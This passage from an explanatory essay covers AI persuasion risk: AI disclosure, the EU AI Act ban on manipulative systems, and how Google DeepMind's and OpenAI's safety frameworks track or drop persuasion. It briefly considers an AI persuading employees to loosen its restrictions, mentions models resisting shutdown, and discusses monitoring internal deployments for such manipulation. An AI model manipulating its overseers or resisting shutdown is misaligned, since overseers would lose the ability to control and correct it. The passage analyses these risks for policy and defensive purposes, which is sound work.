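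Disclosure corrects a mistaken belief about who is writing, but it does little to weaken an argument, as shown in the experiments with labels. Chen and colleagues found the same in conversation, where a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI changed opinions as much as one that claimed to be a person. Hedrih notes that people may have thought the AI was neutral because it was part of a scientific study, and might be more sceptical elsewhere.

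Disclosing that the writer is an AI should help more when people comply because they believe it is a person. A woman who sends money so that her fiancé can fly home has no reason to send it once she knows he is a program. Disclosure would help less with someone who already knows his companion is a chatbot and loves it.

None of these safeguards requires a company to limit its AI to text, but delaying messages and having a person approve them suit text especially well. People are used to waiting for a written reply, so the wait doesn't seem odd.

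### What current rules cover

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban covers a system only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

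The ban's condition about harm excludes many uses of AI. A chatbot that steers readers towards sponsored books would probably be lawful, because choosing a slightly worse novel does a reader little harm. One that changes political opinions with accurate facts would probably be lawful too. The ban would clearly cover an AI that conducted romance frauds, but the criminals running it would already be breaking the law. The ban is therefore most likely to influence legitimate companies whose products could do serious harm, such as makers of companion apps.

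The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if significant harm is likely. Loneliness isn't on the list, though the ban might still protect a lonely child because of the child's age.

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the manipulation level covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level "exploratory".

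The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse, alongside cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It adds lower, early-warning levels for some risks, but not for manipulation. A model that reaches the critical level can go on sale only if the company judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. When judging this, the company may consider whether rival models are just as capable and have fewer safeguards. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

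The condition about safeguards applies only when the company releases a model to the public, not when only employees use it, even though employees are the people an AI would have to persuade to loosen its restrictions. A separate part of the framework deals with models that pursue their own aims, and some of the rules there do cover risky internal use.

OpenAI has gone in the opposite direction. Its 2023 framework tracked persuasion as a possible source of severe harm. Chen and colleagues say the company's way of measuring it had a serious weakness. OpenAI rated its o1 model a medium risk mainly because people judged its messages persuasive, not because the messages had changed anyone's mind, and how persuasive people judge a message to be often doesn't match its actual effect.

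OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated that April, tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company described this as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. It said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework no longer even included persuasion as a subject for research. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory matter.

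The change matters in practice because a company that tracks a capability has to measure it before releasing a model and take precautions if the result is too high. A rule about behaviour sets out what the model must not do, but it doesn't show how persuasive the model would be if someone got round the rule.

OpenAI has since revised both documents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its Astra model had come close to a critical level of hacking ability, a reason unrelated to persuasion. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new Model Spec is built around five values, including honesty and helping people make their own choices. A model that deceived or pressured someone would therefore be breaking the company's rules.

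According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Cutting off the internet limits what a model can do by itself, but an engineer who reads its messages still has internet access. To protect against persuasion, the monitoring would have to detect manipulation that might look like a friendly, sensible request to a colleague.
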